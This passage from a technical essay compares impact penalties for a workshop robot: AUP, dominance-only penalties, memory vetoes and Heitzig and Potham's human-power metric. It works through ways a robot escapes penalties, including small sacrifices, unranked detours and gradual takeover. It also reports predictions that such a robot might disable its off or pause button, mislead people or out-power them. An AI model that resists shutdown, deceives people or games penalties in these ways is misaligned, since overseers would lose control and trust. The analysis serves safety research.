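Independence is too pessimistic, because many goals depend on the same things. A simple way to model this is to draw $n+1$ independent standard normal numbers $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and let the change for goal $i$ be

$$\Delta_i = Z_i - Z_0.$$

Each change has a variance of 2, and any two changes have a covariance of 1 because they share $Z_0$, so their correlation is 1/2. All the changes are positive exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the $n+1$ numbers. By symmetry, the chance of that is $1/(n+1)$. All of them are negative exactly when $Z_0$ is the largest, which is equally likely. The chance that the goals agree is therefore

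$$\frac{2}{n+1},$$

or 50% for three goals and 18% for ten. The same result holds for any normal changes with a mean of zero and pairwise correlations of 1/2, since rescaling a change does not affect its sign.

The table adds a column for a correlation of 0.9, which requires numerical integration.

| Goals that change | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
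| 5 | 6% | 33% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 61% |
| 30 | about 0 | 6% | 50% |

Even when changes in power are strongly correlated across ten goals, a dominance-only penalty leaves nearly 40% of the changes unpenalized. At the other extreme, if the goals compete for a fixed number of machine hours, a gain for one goal is always a loss for another. The changes then add up to zero, so the penalty never applies.

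Goals that an action doesn't affect do not break the agreement, so $n$ should count only the goals that change. Ruining the saw affects one goal of the three, so dominance always ranks it. But this requires the changes for goals 2 and 3 to be exactly zero, and a robot that learns its attainable utilities will estimate them as small positive or negative numbers. If the errors are independent and equally likely to have either sign, both estimates will be negative, matching the loss on goal 1, only one time in four. The rule then fails to rank the ruined saw three times in four, even though the error in each estimate may be tiny. The same errors would barely change the AUP penalty.

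Turner and colleagues took the success of five random goals in the Options gridworld as evidence that goals are correlated. That is encouraging for AUP, which needs only some goal on the list to register the side effect. A dominance-only penalty also needs the changes to have the same sign across goals, which the experiment did not measure.

The everyday examples in the same paper suggest that the signs often differ, because progress on one goal comes at the expense of another. Reading a paper takes time away from learning woodworking, and going on a hike makes it slower to reach the airport. By contrast, spilled paint, one of the paper's examples of an accident, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. A dominance-only penalty is therefore likely to catch more accidents than deliberate changes in what the robot is equipped to do.

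All these rates are for random changes, but the robot chooses its actions. Suppose it has ten profitable options, and dominance ranks each with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is unranked, and so exempt from the penalty, is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. A robot that maximizes its score will tend to find such an option.

### A small sacrifice exempts a large gain

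Suppose the robot takes the neighbor's electricity but connects it only to the saw and the press, running the cable along the ceiling. Its attainable utilities become (8, 8, 5), which dominates the baseline of (5, 5, 5). The AUP penalty is 6/15, or 0.40. If the robot lays the cable across the floor instead, the workshop becomes slightly harder to keep tidy, and the utilities become (8, 8, 4.9). These are incomparable with (5, 5, 5), so the dominance-only penalty is zero.

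If the task reward is 1.0 either way, the robot scores 0.60 with the cable on the ceiling and 1.00 with the cable on the floor, so the rule rewards it for leaving the cable where people will trip over it. Under AUP, by contrast, putting the cable on the floor raises the total change by 0.1 to 6.1, which lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.59.

The size of the gain makes no difference. A robot with attainable utilities of (1000, 1000, 4.9) would pay nothing either. In general, if the rule would charge $c$ for a gain in power, and the cheapest way to make some goal slightly worse costs the robot $\kappa$ in task reward, the gain effectively costs it

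$$\min(c, \kappa).$$

Raising $\lambda$ increases $c$ but does not change $\kappa$. Beyond a certain point, a heavier penalty only increases the chance that the robot makes the sacrifice.

The robot may lay the cable on the floor because that is quicker, without looking for a loophole. A rule that penalizes only dominated losses can also leave harm to people unpenalized. If the figures describe the abilities of someone who works in the shop, a change to (2, 2, 5.1) wrecks both machines and leaves the floor a little easier to sweep, and the rule does not penalize it.

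People also find some options hard to compare. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, and making Michelangelo slightly more creative would not change that. But Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Chang calls options like Mozart and Michelangelo "on a par", meaning that a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other, but a large improvement does. Under dominance, no improvement in two goals can make up for even the smallest loss in the third. Most people would say that a robot with figures of (1000, 1000, 4.9) has gained power, so dominance treats far more changes as incomparable than people do.

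One remedy is to ignore changes smaller than a margin. With a margin of 0.5 per goal, the cable on the floor counts as no change for goal 3, so the takeover counts as a gain again. The margin also removes most of the problems caused by estimation errors. But the designer has to choose it in each goal's own units, and the robot can still escape the penalty by making the workshop 0.6 harder to tidy. Small losses can also add up without being counted, since ten separate losses of 0.4 on every goal would each count as no change.

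### Drift through unranked steps

A robot can also gain power in stages without taking any step that the ordering ranks. On Monday it converts the press, which changes its attainable utilities from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 2, 5). On Tuesday the neighbors unexpectedly leave their switch room open, and the robot takes their electricity and puts the motor back in the press, which changes the utilities to (8, 8, 8). Tuesday's step is also incomparable with doing nothing, because it lowers goal 1 from 9 to 8 and raises the other two. The robot receives no penalty for either step, even though (8, 8, 8) dominates the original (5, 5, 5).

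If the robot instead botches Tuesday's refit and damages both machines, the figures may end at (4, 4, 4). That is better than (9, 2, 5) for goal 2 but worse for goals 1 and 3, so the step again goes unpenalized, even though every goal is now worse off than on Monday morning.

It matters that the neighbors' mistake was unexpected. Attainable utility includes whatever the robot could do later, so if the robot had foreseen Tuesday's opportunity, its figures for Monday would already have reflected it. This kind of drift therefore occurs only when there are surprises, lucky outcomes or a model that looks only a short way ahead, all of which will be common for robots in real workshops.

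The robot can get from any situation to any other with a single detour if it can find an intermediate situation that is better than both for some goal and worse than both for another. Such detours are easy to find when the list of goals is long, because hardly any steps are ranked.

AUP does not have this weakness. Monday's changes add up to 7, and Tuesday's changes of −1, +6 and +3 add up to 10, so the two steps cost 17 units. Going directly to (8, 8, 8) would have cost 9. For the path that ends at (4, 4, 4), the steps cost $7 + 8 = 15$ units, compared with 3 directly. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the lists of attainable utilities before, between and after the two steps, the triangle inequality guarantees that

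$$\sum_i |w_i - u_i| \;\le\; \sum_i |v_i - u_i| + \sum_i |w_i - v_i|.$$

A detour can therefore never incur a smaller penalty than the direct route. This guarantee assumes that waiting changes nothing, so that the baseline for the second step is where the first step ended. If the figures would have moved from $v$ toward $w$ on their own overnight, the penalty covers only the remaining distance.

The guarantee can also fail if the scale is total attainable utility, which grows as the robot gains power. Raising all three goals from 5 to 8 in one step gives a penalty of $9/15 = 0.60$. Two equal steps give a total penalty of $4.5/15 + 4.5/19.5$, or about 0.53, and with many tiny steps the total approaches $\ln(24/15)$, about 0.47. A gradual takeover is thus penalized about a fifth less than a sudden one. The designer can prevent this by fixing the scale at the start.

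Some slow changes are easier to catch with an ordering than with a measure of size. Oberman describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. A message can build this kind of reliance even if it recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway. Such a message doesn't change what happens, so no limit on how far each message may shift events will detect it, however low. But Oberman proves, under the assumptions described earlier, that growing reliance never increases the value the person can guarantee for any goal. Whenever it lowers that value for some goal, dominance ranks the change as a loss, even a very small one.

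### Incomplete preferences and money pumps

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem for agents with incomplete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

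The standard objection to such gaps is that they make an agent exploitable. In the simplest case that Gustafsson (2022) discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent owns the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and lose a dollar it could have kept. Similarly, the robot that went from (5, 5, 5) through (9, 2, 5) to (4, 4, 4) made two incomparable changes and ended up lower in every component than it started.

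Gustafsson points out that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop after the first swap, since its preferences don't require it to continue. This is less reassuring for a robot with a dominance-only penalty, which uses task reward to choose between options that the ordering leaves unranked. If both steps earn enough task reward, the robot will take both every time.

A cautious agent could refuse the first swap, because swapping gets it nothing it prefers to the egg and might leave it with something worse. But Gustafsson constructs a sequence of offers in which this caution works against the agent. In the version with the egg and the album, the agent knows all four offers in advance and sees each later offer only if it refuses the one before.

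1. It can pay one dollar and leave with the egg.
2. It can pay two dollars and leave with the egg.
3. It can swap the egg for the album.
4. It can swap the egg for the album minus a dollar.

If the agent refused all four offers, it would keep the egg and pay nothing. But at the fourth offer it might take the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album it could have had at the third, so a cautious agent would accept the third. At the second offer, it might choose either the egg minus two dollars or the album. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg minus two dollars and could not get it anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so it pays the dollar immediately.

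Thornley replies that the agent can safely refuse the first offer as long as its policy is never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent with this policy won't pay two dollars after refusing to pay one, and it won't take the album minus a dollar after refusing the album.

Thornley also proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows the possible trades in advance, plans backward from the end and has transitive preferences. Suppose the agent turned down $A$ and now has to choose between $B$ and $C$. The policy rules out $B$ because $B$ is worse than $A$. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred $B$ to $C$. But then $C$ would also be worse than $A$, and an agent that planned ahead would have taken $A$.

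A simpler policy is to trade only for something strictly better. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley attributes this policy to John Wentworth and points out its drawback. If an agent can swap $A$ for $B$, which it cannot compare with $A$, and then swap $B$ for an improved version of $A$, an agent following this policy will reject the first swap and miss a guaranteed improvement.

Gustafsson argues that policies based on past options are irrational. By the time the agent makes its last choice, the option it turned down is gone, so only the options still available should matter. This may be right about what rationality requires of a person, but a designer needs a way to measure the harm a robot does. If a robot has worn down someone's abilities, the abilities they started with are still the right standard for that harm, even if the robot can no longer restore them, so the designer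 has good reason to make the robot remember them.

### A veto with a memory

Thornley's policy is easy to turn into a veto rule. The robot keeps a list of the situations it could have had by waiting, and compares the result of each new action with everything on the list and with the current baseline. It may not take the action if the result dominates, or is dominated by, any of them. The table applies this rule to a robot that has already moved from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 2, 5).

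| Result of next step | Compared with (9, 2, 5) | Compared with (5, 5, 5) | Ordinary dominance veto | Veto with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8) | incomparable | better | allows | blocks |
| (4, 4, 4) | incomparable | worse | allows | blocks |
| (8, 8, 4.9) | incomparable | incomparable | allows | allows |

Remembering past situations stops both kinds of drift. As long as the world stays still, it also always leaves the robot a permitted action, because the robot can wait in a situation that the rule has already allowed. The list of remembered situations need not grow very long. To detect losses, the robot only has to remember the situations that no other situation on the list dominates, and to detect gains, only those that dominate no other.

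But memory doesn't prevent small sacrifices, as the last row shows, and it can make their effects permanent. The veto lets the robot steal the electricity and leave the cable on the floor, but then blocks it from moving the cable to the ceiling. That move would change the robot's figures from (8, 8, 4.9) to (8, 8, 5), which dominates (5, 5, 5).

A veto with memory also makes the robot act as if it had a more complete ordering than it does. Nothing ranks (4, 4, 4) against (9, 2, 5), yet a robot that remembers (5, 5, 5) will always stay at (9, 2, 5). *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies how far this effect can go. Among the plans that are acceptable now, Petersen's agent picks any that no other such plan dominated earlier. Petersen proves that this agent avoids sure losses and never misses sure gains, even under uncertainty. If unforeseen options appear, the agent's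 past choices can settle some comparisons that its preferences leave open, but not all. The limit depends on how many classes the possible outcomes fall into, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and none in different classes. Under Petersen's assumptions, its choice remains open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

A comment on Petersen's post argues that the limit does little to reassure, because an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans at the start will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. If the off switch gets pressed under one plan but not the other, the agent may work to bring about whichever outcome it picked. The worry is smaller here because a veto on gains and losses of power would restrict what the robot could do to carry out its plan. Still, an overseer can no longer tell what the robot is allowed to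 do by looking at the workshop. Two robots at (9, 2, 5) may have different permissions because one started at (5, 5, 5).

The most serious problem arises when the world changes by itself. Suppose the landlord installs better lighting, which raises the robot's attainable utilities to (6, 6, 6). Waiting now leads to a situation that dominates the remembered (5, 5, 5), so the veto blocks waiting and the robot has to break something. If the saw instead wears out through normal use, waiting leads to a loss, and the robot is allowed only to repair the saw, whether or not repairs are its job. If it cannot repair the saw, it might have no permitted action. A starting-state baseline causes similar interference for the same reason. Thornley's proof does not apply to these cases, because it assumes that the agent knew in advance what it would be able to choose.

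The designer can avoid this by having the robot store changes instead of situations. At each step, the robot compares the result of its action with the result of waiting and adds the difference to a running total for each goal. The new lighting cancels out because it affects both results. Converting the press puts the total at (+4, −3, 0). Taking the electricity and refitting the motor would add (−1, +6, +3) and bring the total to (+3, +3, +3), so the veto blocks it.

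But the running total can go out of date. Suppose the robot ruins the saw by accident, and the owner unexpectedly buys a new one the next day. The workshop is back to normal, but the robot's total for wooden parts is still −3. If the robot then takes enough of the neighbor's electricity to gain 2 on every goal, the total becomes (−1, +2, +2). Under dominance, that is neither a gain nor a loss, so the takeover goes unpenalized because of the old accident. Erasing old entries would fix this, but slow drift would then go unnoticed again, so the designer has to decide how long to keep them.

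### The case for leaving unranked changes free

AUP prevents drift by penalizing every unit of change along the way, but this also leads to large penalties in ordinary use. Suppose the robot switches between jobs all day. Each time it sets up the press, it gains 1 unit for metal parts and loses 1 for wooden parts, and each time it sets up the saw, it does the reverse. After ten switches, the robot is back where it started, but AUP has given it a total penalty of 20 units, compared with a one-time penalty of 9 units for taking over the neighbor's electricity.

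If each switch earns a task reward of 0.05, it is worthwhile only when $0.05 > \lambda \cdot 2/15$, or $\lambda < 0.375$. The takeover still scores at least 0.775 at any such weight, so every weight that permits the robot's ordinary work also permits the takeover. A dominance-only penalty does not penalize the switches, so the designer can set $\lambda$ high enough to deter the takeover.

This problem appears on a small scale in the 2019 gridworlds. Turner and colleagues found that AUP agents with low discount factors received a substantial penalty just for moving, because their attainable utilities depended heavily on what was nearby. Each step takes the agent closer to some goals and further from others, so a dominance-only penalty would usually not penalize movement, for the same reason that discounting makes every pair of states incomparable when all goals count.

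Penalizing unranked changes can also be bad for the people whose abilities are at stake. If the figures describe the person in the workshop, going from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 2, 5) and then to (8, 8, 8) leaves them better off overall, though temporarily worse off for metal parts, as often happens in renovations. A rule that blocks or heavily penalizes the first step leaves the person at (5, 5, 5), just as trading only for something strictly better means missing the improved version of $A$.

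Sometimes there may be no correct penalty. An agent that helps someone go from being poor but mobile to being wealthy but housebound, the two positions in Oberman's example, changes that person's power without clearly increasing or decreasing it. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren, Chang holds that people can settle such hard choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots lack this ability. If they are right, a robot should leave such choices to the person concerned, and penalizing a move in either direction would interfere with that.

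Some proposals for safe agents depend on leaving some options unranked. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), also by Thornley, proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events of different lengths. Such an agent should have no reason to give anything up for a longer life, so it should not resist being switched off. This lack of preference must persist when one option is improved. If adding a few coins to the longer course of events were enough to make the agent prefer it, the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

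Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this insensitivity imposes a "safety tax". In the experiments Thorstad reviews, agents collect coins in a gridworld and can press a button that makes the game longer. Researchers trained them to choose randomly between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as possible given the length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 2 coins, while one that picks each length half the time averages 1.5. The second agent would keep choosing at random however large the difference became, so if the long game offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5 instead of 100.

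A dominance-only penalty loses no performance on unranked actions, because the robot uses the task reward to choose between them and never chooses at random, but it also gives no protection from them. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalty makes both expanding and ruining the saw worse than waiting and leaves the robot free to switch between jobs, whereas AUP with the same weight would make it wait all day. The dominance-only penalty also leaves the robot free to convert the press, which earns it 0.9. If the motor goes back in within the hour, converting the press is just a larger version of the switches the robot makes all day. If removing the motor destroys the press, the workshop can no longer make most of its metal parts, and the penalty is zero only because the saw now runs faster.

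## Filling the gaps with an explicit trade-off

A designer can also extend the partial ordering to rank every pair, keeping the existing rankings and adding one for each unranked pair. This requires deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another. In AUP, the units set this trade-off less visibly.

### Rankings that never contradict dominance

*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) defines a *completion* of a partial ranking as a complete ranking that preserves all of its strict preferences and ties. Any score that rises whenever one attainable utility rises and the others stay the same gives a completion of dominance.

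Completions can disagree about any pair that a transitive ordering leaves unranked. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives this from a theorem by Kotaro Suzumura, which implies that one completion ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher. In the workshop, dominance ranks expand above wait and wait above damage. A completion can put convert in any of seven places: level with one of the three, between two neighbouring options, above all three, or below all three.

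Nishimura and Ok look for the completion closest to the original ordering. They measure the distance between two orderings by counting, for every possible menu of options, the options that are unbeaten under one ordering but not the other, and summing the counts. On a finite two-dimensional grid, the closest completion ranks points by the sum of their coordinates. This is an argument for equal weights, although the designer has already chosen the units by choosing the grid's steps.

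The result also depends on which alternatives the set contains. If the set is a grid of whole-number values for goals 1 and 2, converting the press scores 9 + 2 = 11, just above waiting at 10 and far below expanding at 16. If the set contains only the four workshop actions, the closest completion ranks converting equal to expanding, because no action dominates either.

Hack (2023) notes in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* that a single function generally cannot represent an ordering faithfully. A score for the workshop doesn't show which of its rankings come from dominance and which the designer added, so the full list of attainable utilities is worth keeping as well.

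### An average, a minimum and a power sum

The table applies three scores to the workshop. The third, a convex power sum, raises each attainable utility to a power above 1 (here 2) and adds the results.

| Score | wait | expand | damage | convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Worst-off goal | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 75 | 192 | 54 | 110 |

All three give the same order for the pairs that dominance ranks, and they all put convert below expand. The average puts convert slightly above wait and clearly above damage, because the 4 units gained outweigh the 3 lost.

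The sum of squares gives the same order but favors converting more strongly, because squaring makes high values count for more. With half the weight on goal 2, as before, converting is a loss under the average but a gain under the weighted sum of squares (28.5 against 25). With an exponent of 10, converting ranks above expanding, because $9^{10}$ is more than three times $8^{10}$.

Ranking by the worst-off goal reverses the order of convert and wait. Convert falls below wait and ties with damage, because convert and damage each leave one goal at 2. This is a cautious way to rate a person's abilities if nobody knows which goal the person will turn out to have.

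However, the minimum can miss strict improvements. When the robot ran the stolen electricity along the ceiling, its attainable utilities went from (5, 5, 5) to (8, 8, 5). The minimum stayed at 5, so the takeover doesn't count as a gain. The minimum is therefore not a completion in Nishimura and Ok's sense. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a weaker requirement that, like Oberman's, allows ties between strictly ranked options but no reversals. A designer who wants to keep the strict rankings can add a tenth of the average to the minimum, which gives 5.7 for the takeover and 5.5 for waiting.

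### From a score to a penalty

The designer has to choose a scale for the score as well as a ranking, because the penalty depends on how much the score changes from one situation to another. Three scores that rank situations identically can still disagree about the size of a change. Converting the press is 30% as large a gain as expanding if the score is the sum of squares, 35% if it is the square root of the average square, and 41% if it is the logarithm of the sum of squares.

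If the penalty is proportional to the change in a score, the robot cannot lower it by taking a detour, provided that waiting changes nothing. Going from (5, 5, 5) through (9, 2, 5) to (8, 8, 8) raises the average by 1/3 and then by 8/3, for a total of 3, the same as going directly. Small sacrifices hardly lower the penalty either. Leaving the cable on the floor reduces the average gain only from 2 to 1.97, whereas under the dominance-only penalty it let the robot take over without any penalty. Switching between jobs that move one unit from one goal to another doesn't change the average, so routine work is still not penalized.

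The drawback of an average is still that even trades cancel out, including irreversible ones that a person would care about.

### Penalizing the largest gain under any permitted weighting

A designer who is unsure about the weights may still be able to rule some out. Let $W$ be the set of weightings that remain, each adding up to 1. A cautious penalty on the robot's power uses the largest gain under any of them:

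$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_{w\in W}\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big).$$

Decision theorists use a similar rule for uncertain probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) starts from a ranking that requires agreement under every probability distribution in a set, and completes it by comparing each option's lowest expected utility. According to *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), an axiom called caution leads to this rule, and an opposite axiom called abandon leads to comparing the highest expected utilities. For a penalty on an agent's power, the careful assumption is the largest gain in power.

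If $W$ contains every weighting, the penalty equals the largest gain for any single goal, or zero if no goal gains. A weighted average of the changes cannot exceed the largest of them, and putting all the weight on that goal reaches it. If each of $n$ goals must get a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum becomes

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \Delta_i + (1-n\varepsilon)\max_i \Delta_i,$$

because the weight left over after the minimums goes to the goal that gains most.

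| Permitted weightings | expand | damage | convert | Ten job switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| At least 1/4 for each goal | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| All weightings | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the designer permits all weightings, no sacrifice can reduce the penalty for a gain, but ten ordinary switches incur more than three times the penalty for taking the neighbor's electricity. The middle row looks like the best compromise here, but only because the designer has ruled out weightings that nearly ignore a goal.

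With all weightings permitted, the penalty for moving from (9, 2, 5) to (2, 9, 5) is 7, and so is the penalty for moving back. No score can rise in both directions, so this penalty isn't a change in any score. A detour still can't lower the total penalty, because the weighting that makes the direct move look largest also applies to each step. Damage isn't penalized, because the formula covers only gains. If the designer penalizes losses in the same way and permits all weightings, the penalty becomes the largest change for any single goal, which is the quantity that separate limits on each goal restrict.

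### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

The fullest attempt to fill the gaps for human power is the objective by Heitzig and Potham, which builds its trade-offs from axioms. It begins with a person's *goal-attainment capability*. A goal is a set of states that the person might want to reach. The capability $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the current state $s$ is already in goal $g$, and 0 if the world has ended without reaching it. Otherwise,

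$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Capability is therefore the discounted probability of attaining the goal. The probabilities come from a model of what the person would actually do with that goal, including their mistakes and their expectations about others. Six axioms narrow the possible formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one that remained.

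Next, they combine capabilities across goals. They require that power

- depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are (neutrality),
- rise continuously with each capability,
- compare two situations in the same way whatever the level of a goal on which they agree (independence),
- stay the same if someone adds an unreachable goal to the list.

These conditions force a sum of transformed capabilities. A further axiom, *reliability preference*, makes power rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The transformation must therefore be convex. Another axiom, *delay invariance*, requires that multiplying every capability by the same factor never reverse a comparison, which leaves only $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ above 1. Finally, the power a person has in two unrelated situations should add up, and this forces the logarithm:

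$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

A person who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, is worth $\log_2(4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits. The axioms permit any exponent $\zeta$ above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric: full control over $k$ outcomes gives $\log_2 k$ bits, and pure chance among them gives $-\log_2 k$.

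### Combining people

With several people, individual powers $I_h$ combine into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

This form follows from similar axioms plus two that protect the weak. The first is that adding an all-powerful person must not change the total. The second is that either a transfer from a more powerful to a less powerful person must raise the total, or some losses must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. If everyone starts with 1 bit, taking that bit from one person outweighs any gains to $k$ others as long as $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. This protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person when $\xi = 1$, and against gains to seven others when $\xi = 3$.

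Gains to one person can offset smaller losses to another. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that with $\xi = 1$ and many options, taking one option from a person is acceptable if an equally powerful person gains at least two. Someone with twice as many options as the person who loses one would have to gain at least five.

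An objective that leaves people out can harm them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment, measured by how strongly the user's next three moves affect the resulting state. They tested the assistants in 400 random 5×5 grids. In 27% to 56% of cases, depending on the assistant's abilities, a bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner.

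Yang and colleagues then gave the user and the bystander equal weight. In the 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less reward. They note that there is no ground truth about whom the assistant should prioritize.

Heitzig and Potham also combine power over time and across uncertain futures. Their axioms permit a plain average, a formula that favors uneven power, or one that penalizes it, and Heitzig and Potham choose the last. The robot then picks actions by *soft maximization*, with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after the action. With $\beta = 5$, an action that is better by one bit is 32 times as likely. They keep $\beta$ finite because the metric may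 miss important aspects of power, and an agent that fully maximized it might drive those to extremes. However, a finite $\beta$ can make the robot likely to choose a worse action when there are many of them. For example, 32 actions that are each one bit worse than the best would together be as likely as the best one.

### Can the axioms be defended without knowing anyone's goals?

Strict increase reproduces dominance and requires no knowledge of goals. Neutrality goes further by making capabilities of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) equal, whereas dominance leaves them unranked. Treating goals alike seems reasonable when nobody knows which ones people have, but the result then depends on what counts as one goal, as it does under AUP. If the workshop's list had three kinds of metal parts instead of one, converting the press would lower the sum of squares (from 125 to 118) instead of raising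 it.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the metric. They suggest making each state of the world model a goal. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

Reliability preference also ranks new pairs. If capabilities for two goals shift from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3), it ranks the change as a gain in power. Not knowing which goal one will have doesn't justify this by itself, because a person who is equally likely to have either goal has a 50% chance of attaining it both before and after the shift. Someone afraid of ending up with the second goal would consider the change a loss. The coin-toss example is a decent argument for valuing certainty, but it depends on attitudes to risk, which differ between people.

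The exponent $\zeta$ matters for the same reason. Going from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) lowers power when $\zeta = 1.1$ and raises it when $\zeta = 2$, though both exponents satisfy all the axioms.

Inequality aversion ranks changes that help one person and hurt another. A designer can defend it on moral grounds without knowing what either person wants, provided a bit of power means the same for both. Using probabilities helps because nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. But if one person's list of goals is more finely divided than another's, their bits still aren't comparable.

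### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham find that, in simple models, the robot would avoid overwhelming people with options. If a person chooses with some randomness, described by a rationality parameter $\beta_h$, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19.

The robot would also ask for confirmation. In a model where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay carries a 1% penalty, the robot asks once before obeying. This raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time would lower it slightly. The robot would also tend to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would usually favor splitting money or other resources equally.

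Other predictions are less welcome:

- The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- It might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would lead them into a worse outcome.
- It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

The robot would usually leave a pause button working, but not always. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot keeps the button enabled only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. It would therefore disable the button for people who often want to pause it.

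Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured aggregate human power. But disabling an off switch is one of the main things an impact penalty is supposed to prevent, so a designer should count it as a serious drawback. Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will fail or be corrupted, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

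There is little experimental evidence so far. In a small gridworld from the 2025 paper, a robot that did not know a person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test trade-offs between people.

### Li and Dennis on power within a team

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explicit trade-off between task reward and power in teams of artificial agents. They define agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected total reward by acting against it for a single step:

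$$\text{power}(j \text{ over } i) = Q_i(\text{usual action of } j) - \min_{a_j} Q_i(a_j).$$

Here $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward if everyone follows their usual policies after that step. Because the task reward is the only goal that counts, no changes are incomparable. Each agent maximizes the sum, over all steps, of its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others have over it. With several teammates, the measure averages their power, so it cannot distinguish one very powerful teammate from several moderately powerful ones. Li and Dennis leave the best way to combine teammates' power for future work.

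In their simplest game, one move earns 3 but lets the other player reduce this to 0, while another earns a guaranteed 2. The risky move is worth $3 - 3\lambda$, so an agent takes the guaranteed 2 once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. They prove that every finite game has, for any $\lambda$, a set of policies in which each agent makes its best trade-off given the others' policies.

Two training methods implement this trade-off. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) makes a teammate act adversarially with probability $\lambda$ at each step. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the possible harm at every step and subtracts $\lambda$ times that amount from the reward. PRIM gives a steadier training signal but needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

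Both methods apply the trade-off in every state. If the agents considered power only at the start, they would stop guarding against a teammate after its first failure, when they have the most reason to be cautious.

The main tests used a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents make soup from either tomatoes or onions. The fastest plan produces nine soups, but one agent uses a shared pot that the other can spoil by adding the wrong ingredient. Using two private pots instead produces eight. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion and a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second. The table shows averages over five trials.

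| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled soup | task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Spoiled soup | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Spoiled soup | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion | task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
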